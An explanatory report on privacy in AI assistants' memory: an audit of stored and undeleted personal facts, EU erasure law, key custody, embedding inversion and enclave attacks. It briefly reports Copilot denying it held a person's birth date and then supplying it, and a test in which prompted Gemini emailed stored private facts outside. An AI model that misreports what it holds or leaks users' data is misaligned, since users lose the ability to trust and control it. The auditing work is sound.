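### What the assistants stored

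ChatGPT stored the most facts, including 91% of the health facts. Claude stored the fewest of the five but kept all the financial facts, so its low total does little to protect someone who wants to keep a debt private.

The share of information Copilot stored rose by 25 percentage points with pasted text. Gemini stored none of the sensitive life events after ordinary chats but all of them after pasted text. Claude went from storing none of the identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, to storing half. If Lena pastes in an email from her clinic that reads "remember to fast before your colonoscopy", the word "remember" could lead the software to save her health information, even though the clinic was addressing her. Replika's share fell from 59% to 47%. This suggests either that the cue does not work everywhere or that differences of this size can arise by chance.

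### How much of it users could see

*FORGETMENOT* reports that the gap between stored and visible memory averages around 20%, measured in percentage points. After ordinary chats, direct questions recovered 42% of the facts on average, while the visible lists held 21%. The lists therefore showed about half of what the assistants could produce, not the four fifths that a 20% gap might suggest.

The average also covers very different products. ChatGPT's gap was 31 points, and Claude's was zero. Claude's zero compares totals, not contents. By the auditors' full count it had stored 26 of the facts, while its list held 21. Gemini showed users none of the facts in either set-up. Copilot showed none after ordinary chats but about 40% after pasted text. Google's current notice describes a memory summary that eligible users can view and edit, so Gemini's gap may be partly because the accounts lacked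 that feature.

Asking the assistant "What do you remember about me?" did not produce a full list. ChatGPT gave 31% of the facts and Claude 6%. An assistant could also deny having information it held. Copilot denied having one invented person's date of birth when the auditors asked directly, then supplied it in answer to an indirect prompt.

### What survived deletion

After the auditors deleted the chats and saved memories and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still answered more than a quarter of the direct questions correctly. The facts it revealed included a history of ulcerative colitis, a person's coming out, an estrangement from parents, and drug use. Replika's answers exposed suicidal thoughts. Gemini and Claude did much better, with almost nothing left after ordinary chats and 5% to 8% after pasted text.

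The ChatGPT and Copilot results look worse when compared with the middle condition, in which saved memory was still there. Deleting that memory, the last deletion step, made little difference on these accounts within two days. The share of direct questions answered correctly fell from 35.0% to 26.7% for ChatGPT and from 24.8% to 23.8% for Copilot.

For pasted text, however, deletion cut Copilot's correct answers from 33.3% to 1.9%, even though the same button had almost no effect in the other case. This could happen if the deletion had gone through on some accounts and was still pending on others, or if there was a fault.

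### The email test

The auditors also tested whether stored facts could leave the service. They used only Gemini, because the other assistants did not send emails on their own. With all memory on and the pasted-text facts stored, they prompted Gemini to email an outside address and counted a leak when the email contained a fact that had not appeared in the current conversation. The leak rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 facts (71%) leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name, an immigration status and an emergency operation after a miscarriage.

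The auditors were trying to get the facts out and present the test as a proof of concept, so the 31.9% is not the rate at which ordinary emails leak. A leak matters for retention because the recipient then has a copy that the user can't delete through Gemini. The same is true of information that Gemini passes to other apps, which keep it under their own policies.

### How far the audit goes

The main doubt about the audit is that it tested for deleted facts after only 48 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves 30 days to delete a chat, and OpenAI warns that memory updates take time to spread through its systems. The audit therefore showed that ChatGPT could still use deleted facts after two days, but not that any provider kept them beyond its published limit. Repeating the questions on day 31 would have been far more informative.

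A period for clearing out old copies does not fully justify letting the assistant keep using them. A user who deletes a note about her illness mostly wants the assistant to stop using it. Gemini and Claude came close to that within 48 hours after ordinary chats, so it is possible.

Delayed deletion may also have made the visibility gap look larger than it is. The auditors deleted the chats before they measured storage, and they mention the 48-hour wait only for the full-deletion test. Some of what they call hidden memory could therefore have been deleted chats that the system had not yet cleared. There is some evidence of this in Gemini's results. Its option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the auditors repeated the steps for deleting chats, yet correct answers fell from 10.3% to zero. If the wait was the only other difference, much of Gemini's "hidden" memory was deleted data that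 took time to disappear.

The sample is also narrow. Each deletion figure for direct questions rests on roughly 500 answers (83 facts, two people, three repetitions), all about two invented people whose chats held far more secrets than most people's do. The auditors used only free accounts, and the products have since changed. They deleted ChatGPT's memories from its list of saved notes, which suggests they tested the older design, and Anthropic appears to have moved its users to the new memory after the tests. The results could also understate the risk, because the auditors used fairly simple tricks and a determined attacker might extract more.

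The ranking of products could easily change with a larger sample. The broader findings are less likely to change. These assistants stored a good deal of information that nobody asked them to store, some showed users only part of it, and deleting it did not reliably stop its use within two days.

### What EU law requires

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The regulation's right to erasure lets people demand deletion "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or has no other legal ground after the person withdraws consent. A company normally has a month to respond, so removing a deleted chat within thirty days is roughly in line with that.

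Storage limitation doesn't specify a number of days, which makes it hard to apply to memory. A shop needs a delivery address only until the parcel arrives, but a profile is meant to improve future conversations, so a provider could argue that every note remains necessary forever. That argument is weaker if each note has its own purpose. Lena's secret job hunt (entry 4) ends when she finds a job, and the repayment plan in entry 3 runs for three years. Her colitis is chronic, so a note that keeps seeds out of her recipes could reasonably last as long as she uses the service. None of the three providers publishes expiry dates based on the purpose of each note.

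How a user can get data erased also depends on the legal ground for each use. Google relies on consent for Gemini's memory in the EU, but on contract and its own legitimate interests for most other uses of the chats. If Lena withdraws her consent, Google loses its stated ground for the memory, but the underlying chat may stay until she deletes it or the 18-month period ends.

De-identified copies are the hardest case. Google says it does not delete chats its outside reviewers have seen because those chats are no longer connected to the user's account. The test under the GDPR is broader. Data is still personal if anyone could reasonably identify the person from it, and what Lena wrote may well be enough for that. If the company cannot tell whose data it is, it is mostly exempt from erasure requests unless the person supplies information that identifies the data. Lena could in principle quote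 her messages so that Google can find them, but she would have to know that a reviewer had picked her chat.

Personal data may be harder to delete from a trained model than from stored memory. *FORGETMENOT* quotes draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which acknowledges that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model". Loomba and Leong point out that companies can typically search stored memory by user, much like a conventional customer database, and that duties of access, correction and deletion can apply to it in the same way.

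The auditors ask regulators to require "functional deletion", meaning that a provider can no longer retrieve deleted information or use it in answers or in tasks such as sending email. This would address the failures they found, and an outsider can test it. But it is weaker than erasure, since a provider could meet it and still have the data in a backup or a safety log.

### The order to keep deleted chats

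In 2025 a US court overrode OpenAI's 30-day deletion period. The New York Times and other publishers, who were suing the company, had asked the court to make it preserve users' conversations as possible evidence. A magistrate judge agreed and ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats indefinitely, including those that users deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives the defendant's side, calling the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and based on speculation. Still, the publishers had a clear interest in the order, since a court cannot examine chats that one side has already deleted.

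The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers who built on OpenAI's models, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI appealed and moved the data to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

The duty ended on 26 September 2025. In an October update, OpenAI said that it no longer had to retain new chats indefinitely, or any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It was still holding a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 that it had kept because of the order, and the Times continued to demand that data.

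If Lena had told ChatGPT about her colitis in May 2025 and deleted the chat in mid-June, the usual retention period would have ended in July. The order would have kept her diagnosis on OpenAI's servers until at least late September. She was not a party to the case, and she could not have prevented this by changing her settings.

European law does not clearly resolve such a conflict. The right to erasure has an exception for data that a company needs for legal claims, which OpenAI could have cited. The exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or national law, so an American order does not qualify on its own. When OpenAI addressed whether the order violated the GDPR, it said that it was complying because it had to follow the law and that the demand did not match its privacy standards, but it did not say whether the order was a violation.

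Some businesses have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the replies, so there was nothing of theirs to preserve under the court order.

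## Encrypted storage and who holds the key

The 2025 preservation order mattered to ChatGPT users because OpenAI could read the chats it kept. If users alone had held the encryption keys, OpenAI could have preserved every chat without being able to show a court the contents.

Encryption uses a secret number, the key, to turn readable text (plaintext) into what looks like random characters (ciphertext). With the usual method for stored data, the same key turns the ciphertext back into plaintext. The method is public, so the secrecy depends on the key. A 32-byte key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many for anyone to try. A thief who copies the ciphertext of Lena's entry 1 learns roughly how long the entry is, but needs the key to read about her illness.

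### In transit, at rest and in use

Suppose Lena asks her assistant what to cook tonight. Her phone uses encryption in transit to send the question, so her internet provider cannot read it. The chatbot company's servers decrypt the question when it arrives. They store her profile with encryption at rest, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. The service decrypts the profile too, because the model needs readable text. While the model writes its answer, the question and the profile are both readable in the server's memory. Protecting them at that moment requires encryption in use, and the main practical approach is an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a server.

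A company can encrypt data in transit and at rest and still read all of it. According to *Confer*, a January 2026 heise article about the chatbot of that name, common chatbots are not end-to-end encrypted, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can read users' conversations if they need to.

### Why the key holder matters

BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, is on by default on many Windows computers. Each computer has a recovery key, which Microsoft encourages owners to back up to its cloud. Gizmodo reported that the FBI used a warrant to get the recovery keys for three seized laptops from Microsoft in a Guam fraud investigation, the first known case of its kind. HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims* says that Microsoft gets about 20 such requests a year and often cannot help because the owner never backed up the key with the company. The encryption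 is the same in both situations, so Microsoft's ability to help depends on whether it has a copy of the key.

A service labelled "end-to-end encrypted" may still hold its users' keys. X uses the label for its messaging service, XChat, but *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* explains that X stores users' private keys on its own servers, protected by a password such as a PIN. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so the protection depends on the servers limiting the number of guesses. The post adds that Meta does something similar for Messenger and Instagram, but guards the keys with specialised hardware.

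### A key hierarchy, step by step

Services commonly use one key to lock the data and another to lock that key. Let P be Lena's profile, K a random key and L a locking key:

C = E(K, P)

W = E(L, K)

E(K, P) means "P encrypted with K". The server stores the encrypted profile, C, and the encrypted key, W, called a wrapped key. Anyone who has L can recover K from W, then use K to decrypt C and read the profile, P, even though L does not encrypt the profile directly.

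Because there are two keys, the system doesn't have to re-encrypt Lena's eight months of data if she buys a tablet. It only makes one more wrapped copy of K, a few dozen bytes long. Her phone and tablet can each have their own L, and either L unwraps the same K.

In the provider-held version, the company generates L and keeps it. The alternative is to derive L from something only the user has. Tinfoil's *Passkey Kit* documents free software for doing this with a passkey, a login credential that a device or password manager stores in place of a password. For Lena it would work like this:

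1. Her phone generates K at random.
2. She approves a passkey prompt with her face, fingerprint or PIN. The passkey returns a 32-byte secret, which is the same every time.
3. The app on her phone derives L from that secret.
4. The app encrypts K with L and sends only the result, W, to the server.
5. On a new device that has the passkey, she approves the prompt again. The device derives the same L, downloads W and recovers K.

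The server never has K or L, but the app handles both, and Tinfoil warns that users must still trust the app's code. The app's developer could release an update that copied K. Any service that encrypts data in its own app or web page has the same weakness.

A password can replace the passkey in step 2, but it is less secure. Yubico's *Unlocking Application Secrets* points out that password-derived keys are vulnerable to phishing and offline cracking. In offline cracking, a thief who has stolen W guesses passwords on their own computers, where nothing locks them out after ten failures. Yubico has an interest in this argument because it sells hardware keys, but the argument is sound.

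### Three arrangements for Lena's profile

Providers usually hold the keys, which has real advantages. They can restore access when a user forgets a password, search for misuse and, as ChatGPT now does, build notes from old chats while the user is offline. The drawback is that anyone the provider lets in can read the profile, including Google's reviewers and authorised staff at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff can review chats for support, abuse investigations, legal compliance or model improvement, according to TWiT's *Are Your AI Chatbot Conversations Truly Private?* (2026).

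Lumo, a chatbot from Proton, the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, uses different encryption designs for live conversations and for storage. According to Proton, the user's device encrypts each request in a live conversation with a fresh key, then encrypts that key with the public key of the server that runs the model. Anyone can encrypt data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it, so Proton's other machines pass along requests they cannot read. The model server decrypts the request, answers it and keeps no log.

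For storage, Lena's device would encrypt her message and the reply with a conversation key. A master key unique to her encrypts the conversation keys, her personal key pair encrypts the master key, and her password unlocks the key pair. Her device then sends the encrypted messages to Proton's servers, which cannot decrypt them. Proton calls this "zero-access encryption", and according to its *Lumo Privacy Policy*, the company is "not able to decrypt it anymore".

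The word "anymore" matters because the model server read the message once, and reads it again whenever Lena continues the chat, since her device resends the conversation each time. Proton claims that none of its systems can ever read a user's conversation history, which is true of the stored copy but not of a conversation that the user continues. *Exploring Proton Lumo's "Zero Access Encryption"*, a blog post based on an inspection of the traffic between browser and server, notes that someone could in theory compel Proton to capture a user's new requests as its servers decrypt them.

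CyberInsider reported that Lumo gained a memory feature in June 2026, and that Proton says its zero-access encryption covers the memories too. The model would still receive them as readable text.

Confer, created by Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, keeps the keys on the user's device. Users register with a passkey, and the app derives its other keys from it. According to heise, Confer never has access to them. The model runs in an enclave, which is meant to also keep the operator from reading chats while the model processes them.

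The table shows which threats each arrangement would stop, if Lena's six entries were stored under it.

| Threat | Provider-held keys | Lumo | Keys on Lena's device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disk stolen from the data centre | Yes, if the key is elsewhere | Yes | Yes |
| Dishonest employee | No, if the employee can use the decryption system | Yes for saved chats; no for new messages on the model server | Yes for saved chats; new messages depend on the enclave |
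| Human reviewer | No | Yes for saved chats | Yes for saved chats |
| Court order to the provider | No | Yes for saved chats; an order might reach new messages | Yes for saved chats; new messages depend on the enclave and the app |
| Taken-over account | No | No if the thief has her password; yes if the thief reset it by email or text message | Yes, unless the thief also has her passkey |
| Someone holding her unlocked phone | No | No, while she is signed in | No, once she has opened the app |

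Proton's *Lumo privacy* describes one exception to its rule against sharing chats. Users of one of Lumo's models can choose to send feedback, which goes in anonymised form to Proton and the model's university researchers. Proton could still hand over account data, such as an email address or the last four digits of a payment card, under a court order. A court that cannot get readable chats from the provider may turn to Lena, who can decrypt them.

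No arrangement for holding the key protects Lena from a person with her unlocked phone. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *What if your chatbot was end-to-end encrypted?* makes the same point about encrypted laptops, which are protected only while they are off or before the owner has typed the password. A short screen-lock delay will help Lena more than a different key holder if she worries most about her husband picking up her phone, but the key holder matters a great deal if she worries about his lawyer.

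### Deleting data by destroying its key

Cryptographic erasure means destroying the key and leaving the ciphertext where it is. The July draft of *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, describes the method. NIST published the final version in September. Once the key is destroyed, anyone who wanted the data back would have to break the cipher or guess the key. Destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however much data it protects.

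Cryptographic erasure can work much better than ordinary deletion, which has to find every copy. If all copies of Lena's chats are encrypted under one key, destroying that key makes them unreadable at once, including a backup that nobody has looked at for months. Overwriting can also miss data, because flash drives move data around internally and software often cannot reach the cells that held the old version. A company that rents cloud storage has no access to the physical disks, and Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erasure may be its only option.

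The method can erase a piece of data separately only if that data has its own key. If a provider used one key for a million users, it could not erase Lena's profile without erasing everyone's. A key for each user allows it to erase one account, and a key for each conversation, as in Lumo, would allow it to erase one chat. The provider would need a separate key for entry 6 ("probably depressed") to erase only that entry.

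Cryptographic erasure fails when a readable copy exists elsewhere. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it for a drive that held sensitive data before anyone turned encryption on. Similarly, destroying the key to Lena's account would not necessarily affect the detached copy of a chat that a Google reviewer has read, an email that the assistant sent to a recruiter, or text already in a training set.

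Erasing data by destroying its key also fails when a spare key exists. The draft recommends this method only when the organisation can destroy every copy of the key, and warns about keys that someone has backed up or deposited with a third party. According to NIST (2025), the final version clarifies when keys managed outside the device are potentially acceptable. For Lena, the spare could be an old copy of W in a backup. As long as she has the passkey that opens it, deleting the current W from the server does not permanently erase her data.

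If the provider holds the keys, a user has to take the company's word that it destroyed them all. She could destroy them herself if she held them, provided she remembered every device and recovery method.

### Lost keys, recovery and syncing

If a user loses the only key to their encrypted profile, the profile is effectively erased. Tinfoil warns developers that a user with a single passkey and no other way to recover the key will lose their data if they lose the passkey.

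Regaining access to a Proton account does not by itself unlock the data in it. If Lena forgot her password and reset it by text message, she could sign in again, but her Lumo history would stay locked. Proton's *Recover lost account data after a password reset* lists ways to unlock it, including the old password, a 12-word recovery phrase, a recovery file and a device on which she is still signed in. She must have set up the recovery method before the reset, though the device method is on by default in Proton's web apps. The lock is inconvenient for her, but it stops a thief who has taken over her phone number from reading her chats.

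As Proton explains in its account of data recovery, the recovery phrase is essentially a second password that encrypts a copy of the key. Anyone who finds the paper it is written on could use it as a spare key. Each recovery method lowers the chance that Lena will lose her profile but slightly raises the chance that someone else will open it.

Keeping everything on one device avoids some of these problems but prevents syncing. PayPerQ, a chat service, used to store conversations only on the user's device by default, so a chat started on a laptop didn't appear on the user's phone. In *Introducing Passkey-Encrypted Chats*, Ahlborg presents synced, encrypted chats as the solution.

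Passkeys do not yet work equally well everywhere. According to Corbado, a passkey vendor, Windows' built-in passkey system could not supply the secret needed in step 2 until an update in February 2026. In tests from August 2026, Apple's and Google's password managers succeeded every time, while other companies' managers had success rates from 0% to 100%. Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that a password manager, a browser and an operating system may all offer to store the same passkey, so users can easily lose track of where it is. Its digital security specialist has had the most success setting up passkeys on a phone first.

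Moving keys between devices can also weaken security. Meta (2026) describes Labyrinth, its system for storing encrypted messages across several devices. Labyrinth aims to protect messages as well as a strong key under the user's control would, but Meta notes that each way of transferring keys depends on different assumptions. Lena's tablet could therefore be less secure than her phone, even if both show the same chats.

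### Search, and what embeddings reveal

Chat-history memory depends on search, and a server cannot run an ordinary search on text it cannot read. One solution is for Lena's device to download and decrypt her chats and search them itself, but this gets slower as her chats accumulate. Another is to encrypt the text but leave its embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) readable, so that the server can still find the chats closest in meaning to a question. However, software can sometimes recover information such as a diagnosis from the embeddings.

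Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested whether an attacker could recover text from its embedding on three embedding systems, including one from OpenAI and one from Mistral. They assumed the attacker has stolen an embedding, knows which system made it and can use that system freely. The attacker first trains a model on pairs of texts and embeddings, in this case from a collection of about 8.8 million web passages, and uses it to guess the text behind the stolen embedding. The attacker then computes the guess's embedding and compares it with the stolen one, and a second model uses the difference to correct the wording. The test allowed up to five corrections.

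The researchers tested the attack on 800 health-related and 800 general prompts, all in English and 60 to 80 characters long. With OpenAI's system, it recovered 47.4% of the health prompts and 24.5% of the general ones exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces. It recovered 31.6% of the health prompts with Mistral's system and 14.8% with an older open model. Preparing the attack on OpenAI's system took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, which a determined criminal could afford.

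These numbers come from one training run per system and from public prompts, not private notes. Many health prompts follow a formula, such as "What are the symptoms of...", which makes part of the sentence easy to guess. The team did not measure how well the attack would do without the embedding. Still, an exact match has to include the right disease, which the formula does not supply. Lena's entry 1 is 65 characters long, within the tested range, although nobody has measured the attack on notes like hers. A longer chat would probably be harder to recover word for word, but an attacker might need only one phrase from it.

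*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes a method, Zero2Text, that requires no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A general language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings come closest to the stolen embedding. The attacker still needs access to the system that made the embedding, but anyone can buy that access if the system is commercial.

Multiplying every embedding by a secret number is the weakest of the proposed defences. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that attackers can undo this by normalising the embedding, which means dividing it by its length. For example, multiplying (0.6, 0.8) by a secret 5 gives (3, 4), which has a length of 5. Dividing by that length gives (0.6, 0.8) again, so the attacker doesn't need to know the secret.

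*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) cites evaluations in which adding random noise to embeddings weakened the standard attacks, but it presents an attack designed for noisy embeddings. Noise also makes the search less accurate, because it distorts the meaning the search relies on.

Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving embeddings the access controls and retention limits that suit the original text. For Lena, that would mean encrypting the embedding of entry 1 with the same key as entry 1. The server could then no longer use the embedding for an ordinary search, so her device would have to do the searching.

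## Processing an encrypted profile without showing it to the provider

Even if Lena alone holds the key to her profile, the encryption protects it only until she asks a question, because the model needs readable text. The strongest models run on servers that belong to someone else, and anyone with enough control of such a server can copy the text while the model processes it.

Companies that want to process an encrypted profile without seeing its contents mostly use enclaves. The alternatives are to run the model on the user's own device, remove sensitive values from text before it leaves the device, or compute on data that stays encrypted throughout.

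### How an enclave works

The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's system in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). The review explains that an enclave works much like a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares its hardware with others), except that the processor isolates it, for instance by encrypting its part of the memory. Neither the server's operating system nor the hypervisor, the software that manages the virtual machines, can read that part. An administrator who copied the memory while a model was working on Lena's question would get ciphertext. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. Nvidia's graphics processors, on which many large models run, have a similar mode.

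Isolation alone does not help Lena much, because the provider chooses the software that runs inside. An enclave could hold a program that sends a copy of every chat to the advertising department. Remote attestation lets her phone find out which program is running before it sends anything:

1. The server starts the enclave, and the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The fingerprint is a short number that comes out completely different if even one byte of the software changes.
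2. The software in the enclave creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprint and the public key. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. Lena's phone checks the signature against the manufacturer's published certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
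5. The phone encrypts her question, and any notes that go with it, so that only the enclave can read them.
6. The enclave decrypts the text, the model writes an answer, and the enclave encrypts the answer for her phone. It then discards everything or, if the service has memory, encrypts the updated profile again before storing it.

The report in step 3 has to contain the public key as well as the fingerprint. Otherwise a dishonest operator could send its own key alongside a genuine report, and Lena's phone would encrypt her question so that the operator could read it.

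### Services that keep nothing

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for the models on its devices. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system. The servers must keep nothing after they answer, technical limits must enforce the privacy promises, and no administrator may have special access while the system runs. An attacker should not be able to single out one person's requests, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software.

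In June 2026 Apple extended the system beyond its own data centres for the first time, to Google Cloud. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) gives Google's account of the announcement. The new servers combine Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip, but Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

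Meta's Incognito Chat applies the same approach to a chatbot. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), it handles only text and runs in enclaves on AMD and Nvidia hardware that even Meta's administrators should be unable to access. Meta has also announced Side Chat, which will let people use its AI privately inside a WhatsApp conversation. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a commentary that welcomes the feature, argues that people who don't feel safe asking about a worrying symptom may not ask. Lena would benefit because she could ask about blood in her stool without creating a record.

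It would not help her with recipes, because she would have to explain her diet every time. One solution is to keep the memory on her device and use the enclave only for processing. *confidential processing is open to everyone* (jer and extro, 2026) describes this arrangement for solstone, a personal memory app from the company sol pbc. The user's journal stays on a device they own. By default a model on that device also processes it, but for $9.99 a month the app can send the processing to an enclave that sol pbc runs in Microsoft's cloud. Before sending anything, the app makes the two checks in step 4. According to the post, the company keeps none of the content.

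### Google's plan for encrypted memory

Private AI Compute, Google's equivalent of Apple's and Meta's systems, also began without memory. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that the system discards a user's data when the session ends, so an attacker who breaks in cannot reach past data. On 23 September 2026, Google announced a memory for the system in Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026). According to Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (2026), Google's reason is that workarounds such as lists of facts and preferences do not give an assistant enough context for continuous help.

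Under the plan, each user gets a separate encrypted database in Google's cloud. The keys exist only on the user's devices, which Google says prevents anyone else, including Google, from accessing the data. If Lena asked for a recipe, her phone would open an encrypted channel to an enclave. The enclave would decrypt her data in isolated memory, answer the question, save anything new and encrypt the database again. She could later continue from the same point on her tablet.

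The enclave needs a key to decrypt anything, so her phone presumably has to send it one, or something derived from one, to use for the length of each request. If so, the claim that keys stay on the devices describes only where Google's system stores them. Someone who compromised the enclave could read her data during a request.

Such a break-in would be more serious than one at a service without memory, where an attacker sees only the questions that arrive during the attack. In Google's planned system, the attacker could also see whatever part of a user's stored history the enclave had decrypted, which in Lena's case could be eight months of it. Device-held keys limit the attack to people who use the service while it is going on, so Lena's database would stay locked if she did not open the assistant that week.

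With this design, the provider also cannot process a user's data while the user is offline, for example to build notes or check old chats for misuse, as it could if it held the keys.

Google has announced this system but has not yet moved a product onto it, so it can still read Gemini profiles. Pogorelec reports that Google's examples, such as assembly instructions that move from smart glasses to a laptop, show what the design could do and are not available features. Google has published an updated technical description, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an outside audit. Trail of Bits, a security firm, lists a September 2026 audit of the memory system among its work.

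### Confer and Leo

Confer, the passkey-based chatbot, already combines an enclave with keys on the user's device.

Leo, the assistant in the Brave browser, stores its chat history on the user's device. In November 2025 Brave began offering a Leo model in enclaves run by NEAR AI, at first only in a test version of the browser. At launch, Brave did the attestation check itself and showed users the result, so they had to trust Brave to check properly and report honestly. In the six-step version, Lena's own device does the check.

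OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, its term for running a model without seeing the prompts, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

### Trust in the chip maker

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes an enclave as a way to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Microsoft may run the server, but AMD's chip prevents Microsoft from reading the data in the enclave. Lena then has to trust AMD, which has no use for her recipes.

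This argument is weaker when one company plays both roles, as Google does by running its large models on chips it designs. Anderson and colleagues point out that a chip's designer can build in a way to copy data out of it, and that there is no practical way to prevent this. They conclude that Google has protected users well against rogue employees, but could expose their data if it decided to "as a whole organization".

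In the reviewed 2025 design, Google could have copied users' data without altering a chip, because the user's phone did not check the chip's report itself. The phone held a fixed public key, and Google's key store held the matching private key. The key store decrypted data only for a server with a token from Borg Prime, the program that coordinates tasks on Google's network. Borg Prime issued tokens after checking the server's report, but Google could have made it issue a false token to a server that copied everything.

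The distinction matters to someone worried about a court order. Enclaves protect well against a rogue administrator, but Lena's husband's lawyer would go to the company, and Google would have to build a way into its own system to comply. That demands far more than handing over a file, but it is technically possible.

Providers try to avoid making users trust a single company. When Apple's system runs on Google Cloud, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for any part that could leak user data if compromised, so one dishonest chip maker should not be enough to expose the data. According to Pogorelec, the 2026 version of Google's system will let devices verify the server software before they send data. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google paired its new confidential AI chip with AMD processors, probably because its already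 audited security software runs only on that type of processor. This adds an outside company, although the model still runs on Google's chip.

### Attacks on enclaves

Researchers have broken enclaves repeatedly. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that needs physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. The team placed a circuit between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so someone who watches for long enough can recognise repeated values without the key. The team used these patterns to recover keys that Intel's chips use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for a fake enclave that will pass the check in step 4.

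Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks of this kind. This limit matters because an enclave should exclude not only remote attackers but also the server's operator, who has physical access to the machine. Apple partly addresses this with a public, append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in its system. If someone extracted a key from a machine they had bought, that machine should not be on the ledger.

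Attackers can also exploit the delay before the industry reacts to a flaw. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable machines still counted as trusted for months after researchers disclosed two sets of attacks on Intel enclaves in 2022. A phone that carried out every check correctly would have sent its data to those machines.

Other weaknesses lie in the software around the enclave. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in Apple's Private Cloud Compute that earned its finder $150,000. In a path traversal, a specially written file name leads a program to files outside the folder it should use.

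NCC Group's most notable finding about Google concerned the relay that hides users' internet addresses. An outside company runs the relay, which passes on each request so that Google's servers do not see where it came from. Anderson and colleagues found that, under particular conditions, an attacker might be able to identify a user from timing alone, because a request that enters the relay and one that leaves it a few thousandths of a second later are probably the same request. The team rated the flaw as hard to exploit. Google replied that so many people use the system at once that matching requests to individuals is difficult, which is plausible for a busy service but less so for a small one. An attacker would need a second flaw to read a request, because this one would reveal only who sent it.

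### Who checks the software

A matching fingerprint proves that a server runs a particular program, but not that the program is harmless. Someone has to read the code, build it and confirm that the result has the published fingerprint. Public logs help by recording which versions ran and when, so a provider can't quietly give one user a different version.

Companies differ in how much outside inspection they allow. Apple publishes the finished programs and gives researchers tools and access to test servers. In 2025 Google began by publishing only the fingerprints of its server programs, which let outsiders confirm that a program had not changed but not see what it did. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish all the software that serves its models, so that auditors can check that it does not log or leak data.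 The sol pbc code is public, and the company built it twice with identical results, but by October 2026 nobody outside the company had repeated the build.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, from a 12-week review of the enclave system behind WhatsApp's AI features. One was that attestation reports were not guaranteed to be fresh, so an attacker could replay an old report from a machine that had since been compromised. To prevent this, a phone should include a new random number in its request and require the chip to sign it. Trail of Bits writes in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that several of the flaws undermined WhatsApp's privacy model and that Meta fixed them all before or after launch. It also warns more broadly that any input the fingerprint does not cover can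 become a vulnerability.

Meta commissioned that review and Google commissioned NCC Group's, which involved 100 days of work but excluded the phone apps and the AMD platform under the enclaves. Paid audits are still useful, and the firms published unflattering findings. But an audit covers one version of the software, and providers update it often.

Miller also describes a real-world case in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited to see whether anyone used them. After this revealed a breach or misuse, OpenRouter, which routes prompts to many providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including Phala, which runs only enclave-based models. Enclave-based providers together carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so even one among the three makes them overrepresented, though the sample is tiny. The disconnection does not establish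 that an enclave leaked, but it suggests that the enclave label alone is no reason to trust a small provider.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, doubts that enclaves, also called trusted execution environments (TEEs), belong in encrypted messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) note that end-to-end encryption gives people a mathematical guarantee that the company cannot read their messages. If AI features run on a company's server, that guarantee depends on hardware, and they question whether enclaves solve this problem. They find AI features less worrying when all the computing happens on the phone. EFF has separately demanded that on-device AI get access to encrypted conversations only if users opt in, and that users have an easy way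 to switch it off.

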